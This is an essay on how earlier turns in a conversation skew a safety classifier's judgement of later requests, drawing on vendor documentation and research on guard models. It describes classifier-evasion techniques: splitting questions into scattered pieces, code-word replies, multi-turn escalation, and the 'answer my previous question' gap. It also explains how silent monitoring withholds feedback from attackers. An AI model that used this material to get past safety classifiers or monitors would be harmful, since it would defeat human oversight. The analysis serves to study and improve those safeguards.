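# How earlier requests can distort a safety classifier's judgement of later ones

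## What a safety classifier reads and when an association is spurious

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm, so that the company running an AI system can block a request, send it to a different model or pass it to a reviewer. It works alongside the assistant, the model that writes the replies. Many classifiers read the conversation so far as well as the newest message, so an earlier request can change what happens to a later one.

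Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and the system refuses. The user then asks how to prune a rose bush, and the system blocks that too, although it would have allowed the same question in a fresh chat.

Staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS) describe almost exactly this failure in *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, their advice on AWS's filtering product, Bedrock Guardrails, reposted by HKU SPACE. In their example, a company has set the filter to block any talk of bananas. A customer asks whether the shop sells bananas and gets a refusal. The customer then asks to book a flight and is refused again, because the word "bananas" is still in the chat log. The staff call running the filter over the whole history one of the most common pitfalls in conversational AI. The example is invented and has no figures, but they evidently see the problem often enough to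 warn customers about it.

### What reaches the classifier

At minimum, a classifier receives the latest message. In Bedrock Guardrails, a developer can wrap that message in a tag so that the filter checks only the text inside it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that adds the tag automatically. According to AWS's *Concepts*, a newer AWS tool accepts either one message or a sequence of turns, so the developer also decides how much history to include.

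Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that its checks on two of those models cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a check.

Classifiers can also judge the reply. Guard models are safety classifiers that are themselves language models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, preprint, October 2024) separates their work into prompt classification, which judges what the user wrote, and response classification, which judges what the assistant wrote back. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exchange classifier, which scores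 the prompt first and then keeps scoring as the assistant writes its reply.

An activation probe reads no text at all. As the assistant processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations, and the probe is a small formula applied to them. Cunningham and colleagues write the basic version as

p(harm at token t) = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The activations at token t depend on every token before it. So if the nerve-agent question is still in the assistant's context, the probe scores activations that the assistant computed with that question present. A developer cannot hand a probe the rose question alone without also cutting the assistant's own memory of the conversation. How strong a trace the old question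 leaves is something only a measurement could settle.

### From a score to a block

A guard model usually answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks the word it assigns each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and Liu and colleagues show how to turn the two logits into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The system blocks when this number reaches a threshold, τ. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a tool that gives the developer a score between 0 and 1 and lets them choose the threshold and the action. The older Bedrock filters have strength settings instead. At "low", the filter blocks only what it rates as harmful with high confidence, and at "high" it also blocks what it rates as harmful with low confidence.

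Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic choose a tolerable refusal rate first, then set the classifier's threshold to match it. In most of their experiments, that rate was 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In their final two-stage system, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a guard model. The score for those cases is a weighted sum of the two logits (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the guard model). During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

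That rate is low, but it is an average over all queries, and presumably very few of those follow a flagged request (one that a classifier scored above its threshold, rightly or wrongly). The rate could be far higher for queries that come right after a flagged request without changing the average much.

Any threshold produces both false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier flags (like the rose question), and false negatives, which are harmful requests that it lets through. Lowering τ reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and companies make that trade knowingly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the safeguards on the company's Fable models "intentionally broad" and admits that they produce more false positives than the company would like. Carry-over, meaning any change in the judgement of a later request caused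 by what came before it, can produce either error by pushing a harmless request over the threshold or a harmful one under it.

### A block by the classifier and a refusal by the assistant

The assistant can also decline a request itself, which is called a model refusal. The person who wanted to prune a rose bush may not be able to tell this from a classifier's block. Developers can distinguish the two more easily, but not perfectly. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention reaches the developer as the status code "refusal", while the assistant's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. But Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes both kinds as arriving under that code, with a second field to identify the classifier responsible. Anyone counting "refusals" in such data needs to check which kind they are counting.

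*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) counts blocks by a model's provider separately from the model's own refusals. It tests eight models on 150 cybersecurity requests, a third of them high-risk. A single refusal rate would have hidden that, on the high-risk requests, one model stood out for blocks by its provider, while another refused some itself and complied with others.

The difference matters because the two failures have separate causes. An assistant might decline the rose question because it refused the previous request, while a classifier might block it because the words "nerve agent" are still in its input. Retraining the assistant would not fix the classifier, and an experiment that shows one of these effects is only indirect evidence for the other.

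### Carry-over, and when it is an error

Write g for the classifier's score, h for the history and x for the new request. The carry-over from h to x is the difference between the score with the history and the score without it:

carry-over = g(h, x) − g(x)

Suppose the blocking threshold is 0.5, and the rose question scores 0.02 alone and 0.30 after the nerve-agent question. The carry-over is large, but the system doesn't block the question. It does block a borderline request whose score moves from 0.48 to 0.52, even though there is very little carry-over. Someone who sees only the verdicts will miss the first case and may overrate the second. If the classifier also reads the reply, y, we compare g(h, x, y) with g(x, y), using the same reply in both. Otherwise, the difference in score may also reflect a change in the reply caused by the history.

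She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, made the same kind of comparison with a different sort of context. They gave guard models requests with and without harmless documents of the kind that a search system retrieves to help an assistant answer. A changed verdict is a "flip", and the flip rate is the share of items that flip in either direction. They call a guard model robust only if it never flips. That standard suits their case because harmless encyclopedia text should not change whether a request is safe.

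That standard is wrong for earlier turns of a conversation. The question "how long does it take to work?" is harmless after a question about aspirin, but not after one about slipping a sedative into someone's drink. Here g(h, x) is a better judgement than g(x), so a classifier with no carry-over at all would be a bad one.

*DailySafe* (2026), a test of assistants in everyday situations, shows that one earlier message can change the right answer to a later request. In one case, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies are the same in both versions. Across 60 such pairs, four assistants went along with the user's plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the danger was present and in 71% to 85% when the earlier message was edited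 to remove it. The test covered assistants rather than classifiers, and the dangers were practical ones, not misuse.

So the thing to ask about any carry-over is how much of it the history justifies. In terms of probability, the justified part is

P(x is harmful | h, x) − P(x is harmful | x)

and a spurious association is carry-over larger than this. For the rose bush the justified part is close to zero, and some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one rose-pruning question in a million serves some harmful purpose. Suppose also that the people with such a purpose are a hundred times likelier than other rose growers to have just asked about nerve agents. By Bayes' rule the odds go up a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. A system that blocked at those odds would turn away roughly 10,000 gardeners for each person it was right to stop. The company may still want to restrict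 someone who asks about nerve agents, but then it is judging the user, and the pruning question adds nothing to the case.

"How long does it take to work?" is different because the probability of harm is very uncertain from the words alone, and the conversation history removes most of that uncertainty.

The subtraction is exact only if the classifier's scores are true probabilities, and often they are not. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found them overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%, and even WildGuard, the best of them on prompts, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Those models are now old, but any score that nobody has checked may have the same problem, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 need not reflect strong evidence. This is one reason to study carry-over with requests like the rose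 question, where people can agree that the justified part is almost nothing without calculating it.

### Three routes from an earlier request to a later block

In the simplest case, the old request is still in the classifier's input, the classifier flags it again, and the system blocks the latest request, whatever it is. This happens in the banana example. The instructions for Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, can lead to this too. As Liu and colleagues reproduce them, they tell the model to check for unsafe content in "User messages in conversations". If one of those messages asks for a nerve agent, "unsafe" is a correct answer about the conversation. The mistake occurs when the system then treats that answer as a judgement of the request about roses.

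In the second route, the classifier does assess the new request, but the history changes its assessment. The rose question might seem suspicious because of the question before it, much as an ambiguous word takes its meaning from the words around it. She and colleagues found a related effect. Their added documents were harmless, so a guard model had nothing in them to object to, yet verdicts flipped in around a tenth of cases. But the requests in that experiment were harmful, and most flips made the guard model miss the harm. The experiment is therefore evidence that surrounding text can change a judgement, but not that it leads classifiers to block harmless requests like the rose question.

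These two routes are hard to tell apart from the outside because deleting the old request stops both. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the history, after a classifier intervenes, and warns that continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". It also warns, on its help page for Opus 5, that the safeguards may act again while the original request remains in the chat. The natural explanation is that the classifier re-reads the old request, but the advice would be the same if the old request instead shifted its judgement of the new one.

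The remaining route is a stored flag, where the system records that something happened and handles later requests differently, whether or not any classifier sees the old text again. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a mild version called "sticky routing". When a classifier declines a request and a fallback model answers instead, Anthropic's servers keep a record of this for about an hour. During that time, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model if the developer has fallback switched on. The rose grower still gets an answer, but from a different model. Anthropic's reason is that a new attempt "would predictably be declined again", which assumes that a conversation flagged once will keep triggering the classifier. The servers identify the conversation by a fingerprint of its opening part, so the record doesn't affect an unrelated new chat.

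Flags on an account can affect requests beyond the conversation that triggered them. In *Our approach to user safety*, Anthropic reserves the right to temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI applies extra checks to some cybersecurity and biology requests, depending on the request and recent account activity. For some of its models, it may also temporarily limit access when signs of suspicious activity pass certain thresholds. An account's record can also count in the user's favour. Anthropic lists "account trust signals" among its ways of blocking fewer legitimate requests.

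A stored flag can leave g(x) unchanged and lower τ, or bypass the classifier altogether. Clearing the chat does not remove a flag on the account. A flag also undermines the obvious experiment of sending the rose question with and without the history and comparing the results. If both requests come from the same flagged account, the system applies the same stricter treatment to both, and the comparison shows no carry-over.

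## The case for judging the whole conversation

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere think a classifier would miss too much harm if it saw only the latest message, even though this could protect the rose grower. A user can spread a harmful project over several messages that each look innocent, or get an assistant to write a reply that nobody would understand without seeing the request. In either case, a classifier that sees only one piece of the conversation may not detect the harm.

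### Replies that hide what they are about

Anthropic ran into disguised replies with its own earlier system, which had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that read only the reply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testers found ways to get past both. Some broke a forbidden question into pieces, scattered them through harmless material such as computer code, and had the assistant put them back together. Others had the assistant answer in code words or riddles. In an example from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, the assistant writes "food flavorings" to mean chemical reagents. On its own that reply seems to be about cooking, but it looks very different next to the message that set up the code.

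An attacker who uses these tricks to get past the classifiers gets much worse help with chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while using each of two such disguises. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers were still worried, because the gap between the two suggests that somebody could find a third disguise that reduces accuracy less.

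Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It rescores the exchange with each batch of tokens the assistant writes, and one flag stops the rest of the reply. This helps when a question is scattered in pieces, because the assistant usually has to reassemble them to answer, and the result often looks like the ciphers the classifier already catches. Anthropic ran its existing input classifier on prompts and replies together, with no special training.

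Anthropic then invited people to break both systems, a practice known as red-teaming. The attackers looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, slightly less than half the rate per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

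This comparison is weaker than it looks. The counts are so small that luck could explain much of the gap. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the smaller batch of queries would still contain two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. The systems also protected different assistants, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older system and Claude Opus 4 for the newer. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because in earlier work a system's resistance depended mainly on its classifiers.

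The difference in model size seems a bigger problem for the comparison. The old system used a small internal model to read the replies, while the new one used a larger model built on Claude Haiku 3.5, so some of the improvement may come from a better model rather than from the extra context. However, later results also favour reading replies in context. Two further systems that did so had 6 vulnerabilities between them in 767,000 queries, although Anthropic had by then changed the classifiers again and some of the questions.

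A classifier that sees more context can refuse fewer queries. In Anthropic's figures for real traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the two-classifier system. Anthropic had tuned both to refuse the same share of a public collection of chats, so a looser threshold is not the obvious explanation. Context can show that a reply is harmless as well as that it is harmful. A list of lethal doses looks bad on its own but ordinary as an answer to a question about which houseplants could poison a cat.

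Anthropic's announcement compares the 0.05% of queries flagged by the later production system with 0.38% for the first version, from 2025. The two systems guarded different models, and Anthropic had rebuilt the classifiers in between, so the drop cannot show how much reading the conversation contributed. The announcement also calls 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

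The experiment is good evidence for reading a reply together with its request, but much weaker evidence for reading a request from ten messages ago. Both of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues print as examples fit into a single message and its reply, so a classifier that read only the latest request and reply would have seen the same material.

### Harm spread over several turns

The argument for reading older messages depends on attacks that are spread over several messages. The user might begin with a broad, acceptable topic and narrow it step by step, or divide a task into parts that look unrelated. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested seven published attack methods of this sort on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with no classifier to protect it. They used 120 harmful goals and allowed several attempts at each. The attacks succeeded for 74.9%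 of the goals on average, with rates ranging from 45.0% to 98.3% depending on the method.

Those figures are for a small, unprotected assistant. They do not prove that a classifier reading one message at a time would miss the same attacks, since some of the later messages may be openly harmful. But if an attacker makes every message look innocent, a classifier that reads each one separately has little evidence of an attack.

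In September 2026, the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described a scientist who had asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to modify a virus. Such research can be legitimate, and Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. It closed the accounts because they combined sensitive work with attempts to conceal it. Anthropic was judging accounts rather than one conversation, but a conversation can pose the same difficulty, since each request may be defensible even when the overall pattern looks bad.

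Miah and colleagues built TRACE, a defence that looks for such patterns. It is a version of the Llama model that they trained to write an assessment before each reply. TRACE first lists signs of manipulation and the turns where they occur. Then it makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is not, and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these to reach an overall score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it gives a full answer, gives a general answer without operational detail, or refuses. TRACE reduced average attack success to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best rival defence. The two attack methods absent from its training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time.

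Evidence of manipulation builds up over a conversation. In the attack conversations, TRACE detected a sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It allowed 97% of first turns and declined 76% of seventh turns. In ordinary conversations it detected almost no such signs at any turn, which suggests that length alone does not trigger detection. It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the conversation history, because an attacker's seventh message may be more blatant than the first.

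TRACE is an assistant that refuses requests rather than a classifier that blocks them, so for comparison Miah and colleagues also tested a guard model, Llama Guard 3, with a rewritten prompt. According to them, the model scores individual messages under its original prompt. In their version, it receives the full conversation and judges the last message, taking into account how the user's requests are changing and "what the cumulative intent is building toward". A message that looks harmless by itself counts as unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harmful content.

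With this guard, average attack success was 55.1%, down from 74.9% without it. The reduction varied widely between attack methods. Success fell from 80.8% to 25.8% for a method that gradually escalates commitments, but only from 98.3% to 94.2% for another. These figures compare the rewritten guard with no guard, so they don't measure the effect of the new wording. They do suggest that access to the conversation is not enough, because TRACE had the same history and did far better, though it was also trained on several of these attacks.

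The rewritten guard prompt makes the verdict depend on where the conversation is heading. A sensible reader would see that somebody who asks about nerve agents and then about roses has moved away from the harmful topic, but a small guard model may detect only that the topic came up.

TRACE's own instructions allow the same mistake. If a conversation has a harmful direction but answering the latest message would need no harmful content, TRACE should give a score of 3 and answer cautiously. But if harmful intent is clear from the conversation as a whole, it should give a score of 5 and refuse. An open request for a nerve agent could meet that description whatever the user asks next. Training also encourages caution, because a score one point too low is penalised twice as heavily as a score one point too high.

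Miah and colleagues recognise this danger and write that a model must stay helpful on harmless turns even during an attack. They also report that TRACE fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, about the same as the unprotected model. This shows that TRACE can handle alarming words, but each prompt was given without any earlier conversation, so the result doesn't test whether earlier requests affect how TRACE judges later ones.

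### How much an earlier request should count

TRACE scores both an innocent and a harmful explanation. This resembles a calculation in probability theory that shows when earlier requests should matter. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that, for a typical message, the odds that answering it would help someone do harm are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a flagged request earlier in the conversation multiplies those odds by 20. The message itself then multiplies them again, by its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier such a message is from someone seeking help with harm than from someone who isn't:

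odds of harm = (1 / 1,000) × 20 × likelihood ratio of the message

A borderline message might have a ratio of 30. In a fresh chat, its odds of harm are 30 to 1,000, or about 3%. After the flagged request, they are 600 to 1,000, or about 38%. A plainly harmless message, like the one about roses, might have a ratio of 0.001. After the same flagged request, its probability of harm is about 0.002%.

| Message | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm in a fresh chat | After a flagged request |
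|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | 0.001 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Borderline | 30 | 3% | 38% |
| Openly harmful | 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.95% |

The earlier request multiplies the odds by 20 in every row, but it changes the decision only in the middle one. The justified carry-over is about 35 percentage points in that row, compared with about 0.002 of a point for the rose question. With a factor of 20, the effect is largest for a message whose probability of harm would be 18% in a fresh chat. The earlier request raises that probability to 82%.

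The arithmetic supports reading the whole conversation, but not raising the risk of every message in it by the same amount. A classifier that ignored the history would treat the borderline message as a 3% risk when the real figure was 38%. Adding the same 35 points to the message about roses would be just as wrong. The same reasoning shows that the rose-bush message should not have been blocked, so people who favour judging the whole conversation do not have to defend that block.

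These odds concern the harm that could come from answering this message, not whether the user means harm. People who mean harm also ask about pruning, so a pruning question would leave the estimated chance that the user means harm at about 2%, roughly a thousand times the risk of harm from answering the question.

A message's likelihood ratio can also depend on earlier messages, as when "How long does it take to work?" follows the question about a sedative. A fixed multiplier for users who have been flagged once would miss this connection, because the sedative question should raise the risk of some later messages and not others. This is a good reason to give the classifier the text of the earlier request, rather than just a note that there was one. It is also a problem for cumulative risk scores, which carry a running total from turn to turn.

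The multiplier of 20 assumes the earlier flag was correct. If nine out of ten such flags were mistakes that revealed nothing about the user, the average multiplier would be about 3, and the borderline message would reach only 8%. A classifier might detect such a mistake if it can re-read the earlier request, but not if the system kept only the flag.

Even when a 38% chance of harmful intent is well founded, the decision to block also depends on how serious the harm could be. If a system blocked a hundred such messages, about 62 of the senders would have had a harmless reason for asking. A company might accept that if the other 38 could be working on a weapon, but not if they could be writing spam.

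### Judging the conversation without blocking it

A probability of 38% may justify having a person review the conversation even if it is too low to justify blocking someone. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a system that works this way. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-assessment because the model that held the conversation also assesses it.

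After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's output gives whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system still holds the results of Claude's processing of the conversation, whereas a separate guard model would have to read it from the beginning.

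On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other tools had not identified.

The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another AI classifier, a more capable model that follows written instructions. If both models flagged a now-harmless conversation because of an old request, their agreement would count as a success. High scores therefore don't rule out a good deal of spurious association.

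A false-positive rate of 1% would be hard to accept in a system that blocked people. It is twenty times the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production classifiers, although the two are not strictly comparable because the 1% applies to conversations and the 0.05% to queries. The rate is easier to accept for self-assessment, which sorts conversations for review and does not block anything, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Anthropic leaves blocking to its existing real-time safeguards, and users never see the assessments.

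According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, the hidden instruction and Claude's answer to it do not enter the context of later turns. A harsh assessment of the nerve-agent question therefore can't affect Claude's answer about roses, although the question itself still can. Claude may well flag the conversation again after the rose answer, but the gardener would still get the advice.

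The same report, by 凤凰网, gives a practical reason for keeping the judgement silent. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. A block shows attackers which message was caught, so they can rephrase it until it gets through, while a silent flag gives them no such feedback. This is a reason not to use self-assessment to block, but other classifiers can still read the history, since Anthropic's exchange classifiers do block and held up well against red-teamers.

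The flags can still have consequences. According to the report, the system groups them by organisation every night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to Anthropic's safety team. A person then decides what the pattern means and can read the earlier requests.

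## The case for judging the latest request on its own

A classifier that never saw the nerve-agent question would have no reason to block the one about roses. People who favour judging the latest request on its own want the classifier to treat each request as if it had opened a new chat. They argue that a harmless request should get the same verdict whatever came before it, and that one flag should not end a conversation that is still useful. Their case comes mostly from the documentation and settings of chat software, and very little from experiments.

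The best argument for judging only the latest request is that the classifier already judged each earlier message when it was the newest. Strands Agents gives this reason for its setting that checks only the latest message, which saves time and money when the filter has already checked the others. If the system refused the nerve-agent question, nobody got help with nerve agents, and judging it again when the user asks about roses seems to protect no one.

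Judging old messages again also repeats old mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages and runs on 1,000 harmless conversations of 20 messages each. If it judges only the latest message, it wrongly blocks about 20 of the 20,000 messages. If it also judges the history, and a flagged message triggers it again every time, each mistake blocks that message and every later one. That is an average of 10.5 messages per mistake, so the total rises to about 210.

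In a conversation of n messages, wrongful blocks increase by a factor of roughly (n + 1)/2, so people in long conversations are affected most. Real users would open a new chat well before their tenth refusal, but they would still lose the conversation.

### How one flagged message blocks the next

The model behind a chatbot usually keeps no memory between requests, so the application stores the conversation as a list of messages and sends the whole list again with each new user message.

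In the rose grower's case, the application adds the nerve-agent question to its list and sends the list to the classifier. The classifier flags it and the user sees a refusal, but the question stays on the list. When the user asks about roses, the application adds the new question and sends both. The classifier flags the text again because it still contains the request for a nerve agent. The same thing happens when the user asks about hedges. The classifier needs no memory of earlier requests for this to happen, because the application resends them each time.

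OpenAI warns developers about this in the instructions for its guardrail software. Its sample program sends each new message along with the stored list of messages, but adds it to the list only if it passes the check. If the check blocks the message, the program drops it, and the next request starts from the unchanged list.

Anthropic also leaves it to developers to reset the conversation after a refusal. In 2025, it told them to do this by "removing or updating the turn that was refused". By 2026, it was telling them to remove or rephrase that turn, or to "clear the conversation history entirely". The 2026 sample program clears the whole history after any refusal. In both versions of the instructions, Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset will bring more refusals.

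One possible reason for the new option is that a developer may not know which turn to delete. Anthropic's example refusal gives a category of harm and a one-sentence explanation, but it doesn't identify the turn. The classifier can also interrupt a reply partway through, in which case the user's latest question may look harmless. Emptying the list means the developer doesn't have to find the turn, but a user who has spent 40 messages describing their soil, their climate and the shape of their garden then has to start again because of one question.

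Anthropic runs these classifiers, so its warning is good evidence that repeated refusals happen. It is weaker evidence about the rose grower, because Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't distinguish between kinds of follow-up. The warning also covers users who should be refused again, such as someone who asks about nerve agents, gets a refusal and then rewords the question. It doesn't show how often cases like the rose grower's occur.

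### Settings that narrow the check

In Amazon's standard interface for chat, the filter checks the whole conversation by default, except for some material such as tool results, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. If the developer tags any text in the messages, the filter checks only the tagged parts. AWS suggests using tags to check only the most recent message. In its example, a user asks for pop songs and then for heavy metal, and the developer tags only the second request.

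In another AWS example, the log shows that the filter checked only the tagged text. The message contains an untagged instruction to answer only with a list of songs and a tagged request for a heavy metal playlist. The filter checked 39 of the 72 characters, and the tagged request is exactly 39 characters long. The filter blocked the request, so none of the text reached the assistant. A developer can use this kind of log to see whether the filter is checking old messages.

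However, AWS contradicts itself about how much the filter skips. It says in one place that the filter ignores untagged text completely, and in another that a filter for forbidden words will still check such text. If the shop that wanted no talk of bananas described them to the filter as a forbidden topic, tagging the latest message should let the customer book a flight. If it instead put "bananas" on a list of forbidden words, the booking might still fail.

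Strands Agents has a second way to deal with the problem, which is on by default. Its *Guardrails* page explains that when the filter blocks a message, the software overwrites that message in the history so that follow-up questions aren't blocked too. The filter can then keep checking the entire conversation, with a short notice in place of the nerve-agent question.

Even that might not remove every trace of the topic. In AWS's example, the user sees the refusal "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." If the application stores that sentence as the assistant's reply and sends it back with the next message, the forbidden words are in the history again. A filter that looks for those words could then flag the refusal. Developers can avoid this by writing refusals that don't name the topic.

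The setting that checks only the latest message can stop doing so after an assistant uses a tool. Assistants often use one, such as a weather service, before they answer, and the tool's result then becomes the last message in the list. *strands.models.bedrock*, Python code from Strands Agents dated early 2026, tags only text or images in the last message. After a tool call, that message contains neither, so the code tags nothing, and under AWS's rules the filter goes back to checking everything. The rose question could pass the first check and then fail once the assistant had looked up the frost dates.

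This is a deduction from the code and AWS's rules, and no one has reported an actual case. The problem would arise only if the nerve-agent question were still in the history, so a developer who leaves the overwriting on should be safe. The TypeScript version of Strands Agents avoids the problem by looking for the last user message that contains text or an image, wherever it is in the list.

LiteLLM, a program that passes requests between applications and models, has two similar settings that would treat the rose grower differently. The first sends Amazon's filter only the newest user message or, when checking replies, only the newest reply. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* says this prevents "unintended blocks" caused by older instructions from the developer, and reduces delay and cost. It would also help the rose grower, because the nerve-agent question would no longer reach the filter.

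With LiteLLM's other setting, the software keeps a fingerprint of each piece of text that the filter has cleared, normally for 24 hours, and doesn't send that text to the filter again. This saves money on harmless conversations, but it wouldn't help the rose grower or anyone else whose history contains a flagged message. The nerve-agent question never passed, so it has no fingerprint, and if it is still in the history, the software will send it to the filter again along with the rose question.

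The latest-message settings in Strands Agents and LiteLLM are both off by default. LiteLLM's developers say they kept the old default to preserve existing behaviour and may change it after hearing from users, so the default doesn't necessarily mean they think checking the whole history is better. They do recommend a full scan for policies that depend on reading new text together with earlier messages.

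### When old messages escape the check

A contributor to Drupal, a free system for building websites, has reported the same behaviour as a fault. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, abhisekmazumdar writes that two of Drupal's filters receive the whole chat history but judge only the final message. One looks for forbidden patterns of text, and the other keeps the conversation on a permitted topic. In the report's example, a user sends a message that a filter would normally catch and then a harmless follow-up. The filter checks only the follow-up and lets it through.

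For the rose grower, that would be the right result. The example also omits that the filter should have caught the first message when it was the newest. The report describes how the code works and proposes a change, but it doesn't describe any harm that followed.

Judging only the latest message can let a blocked request reach the assistant, which weakens the argument that judging an old message again protects nobody. Suppose the filter blocks the nerve-agent question, but the application leaves it in the history. The user then writes, "Please answer my previous question." Those words are harmless on their own, so a filter that sees only the latest message lets them through. But the assistant receives the whole history, including the blocked question. It may still refuse, but the filter is meant for the cases where it doesn't.

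A developer who checks only the latest message also needs to keep blocked messages away from the assistant. OpenAI's sample program does this by never storing them, and Strands Agents does it by overwriting them. Tagging the latest message in Amazon's system does not do this on its own.

Checking only the last message can also hurt harmless users. On a gardening website, a user might ask when to prune roses and then write, "And in a cold year?" The first question shows that the second is about plants, but a filter meant to keep the chat on gardening may block the second if it checks that message alone.

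For Drupal, abhisekmazumdar suggests an option to check every user message individually. Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail* includes an example filter with a similar option switched on. If the filter flags any message, it stops the request. That would catch the user who asks for an answer to the previous question, but it would also block the rose grower for as long as the nerve-agent question stayed in the history. Because the proposed check takes messages one at a time, it still wouldn't detect a harmful project whose parts all look innocent.

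### Reading the conversation but judging the last message

All these settings control which text the filter receives. A developer can instead give the classifier the whole conversation and ask it to judge only the last message. Meta has moved towards this in its instructions for Llama Guard.

In the first version of the Llama Guard instruction, Meta asked for a safety assessment of the user or the assistant "in the above conversation", according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Liu and colleagues reproduce the same wording. Under that instruction, the answer could be "unsafe" even after the user has moved on to roses. For Llama Guard 2, Meta changed the instruction to ask about "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the assistant, so the same answer would be a mistake because the last message is about roses. Meta kept the new wording for Llama Guard 3 and 4.

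A model asked to judge only the latest message can still read the earlier ones. In Meta's example for Llama Guard 3, a user asks the colour of an apple and then the colour of the sky. The model receives both questions and both answers, but Meta asks it to assess only the final answer. Meta also requires developers to include the user's message whenever the model judges a reply, because that message provides "important context".

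Not every guard model has this instruction. One template in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* contains instructions to assess "the above conversation" but then to rate the user message. These tasks are equivalent when there is only one user message, but if there were several, it would be unclear which one to rate.

The difference between reading and judging matters in the sedative example. A filter that receives only "How long does it take to work?" cannot detect the danger, but Llama Guard can read the earlier question and use it to understand the new one. It can do the same with "Please answer my previous question". In the notation used earlier, Amazon's tag gives g(x), so there is no carry-over as long as the filter actually skips the untagged text. Llama Guard gives g(h, x), which allows some carry-over, and that is sometimes desirable.

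Requiring the same verdict whatever came before is therefore too strong, because it gives the wrong result for the sedative request, even though it works for the one about roses. It is more defensible to say that an old request may help the classifier understand a new one, but should not count as a new offence each time the application resends it. That would still protect the rose grower, and people who want the classifier to read the whole conversation could accept most of it. The rewritten Llama Guard prompt that Miah and colleagues tested also has the model judge the last message. It differs from Meta's wording mainly in how much the direction of the conversation should count.

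Meta's approach is less certain to work than Amazon's tag. When the tag works as intended, the filter never receives the old text, so that text can't affect its judgement. Meta's "ONLY THE LAST" is an instruction to a language model, which still processes the nerve-agent question and may not follow the instruction perfectly. Meta also left the prompt's opening line almost unchanged, so Llama Guard 4 is still asked to check for unsafe content in "messages in conversations".

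If the model follows the later instruction, it will stop flagging the old question as though it were new. But the old question could still make the rose question look more suspicious, because the instruction specifies which message to judge and not how much weight to give the others. To rule that out, a developer has to withhold the old text, which leaves the classifier without the context it needs to interpret "How long does it take to work?"

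## The case for letting a user's record count

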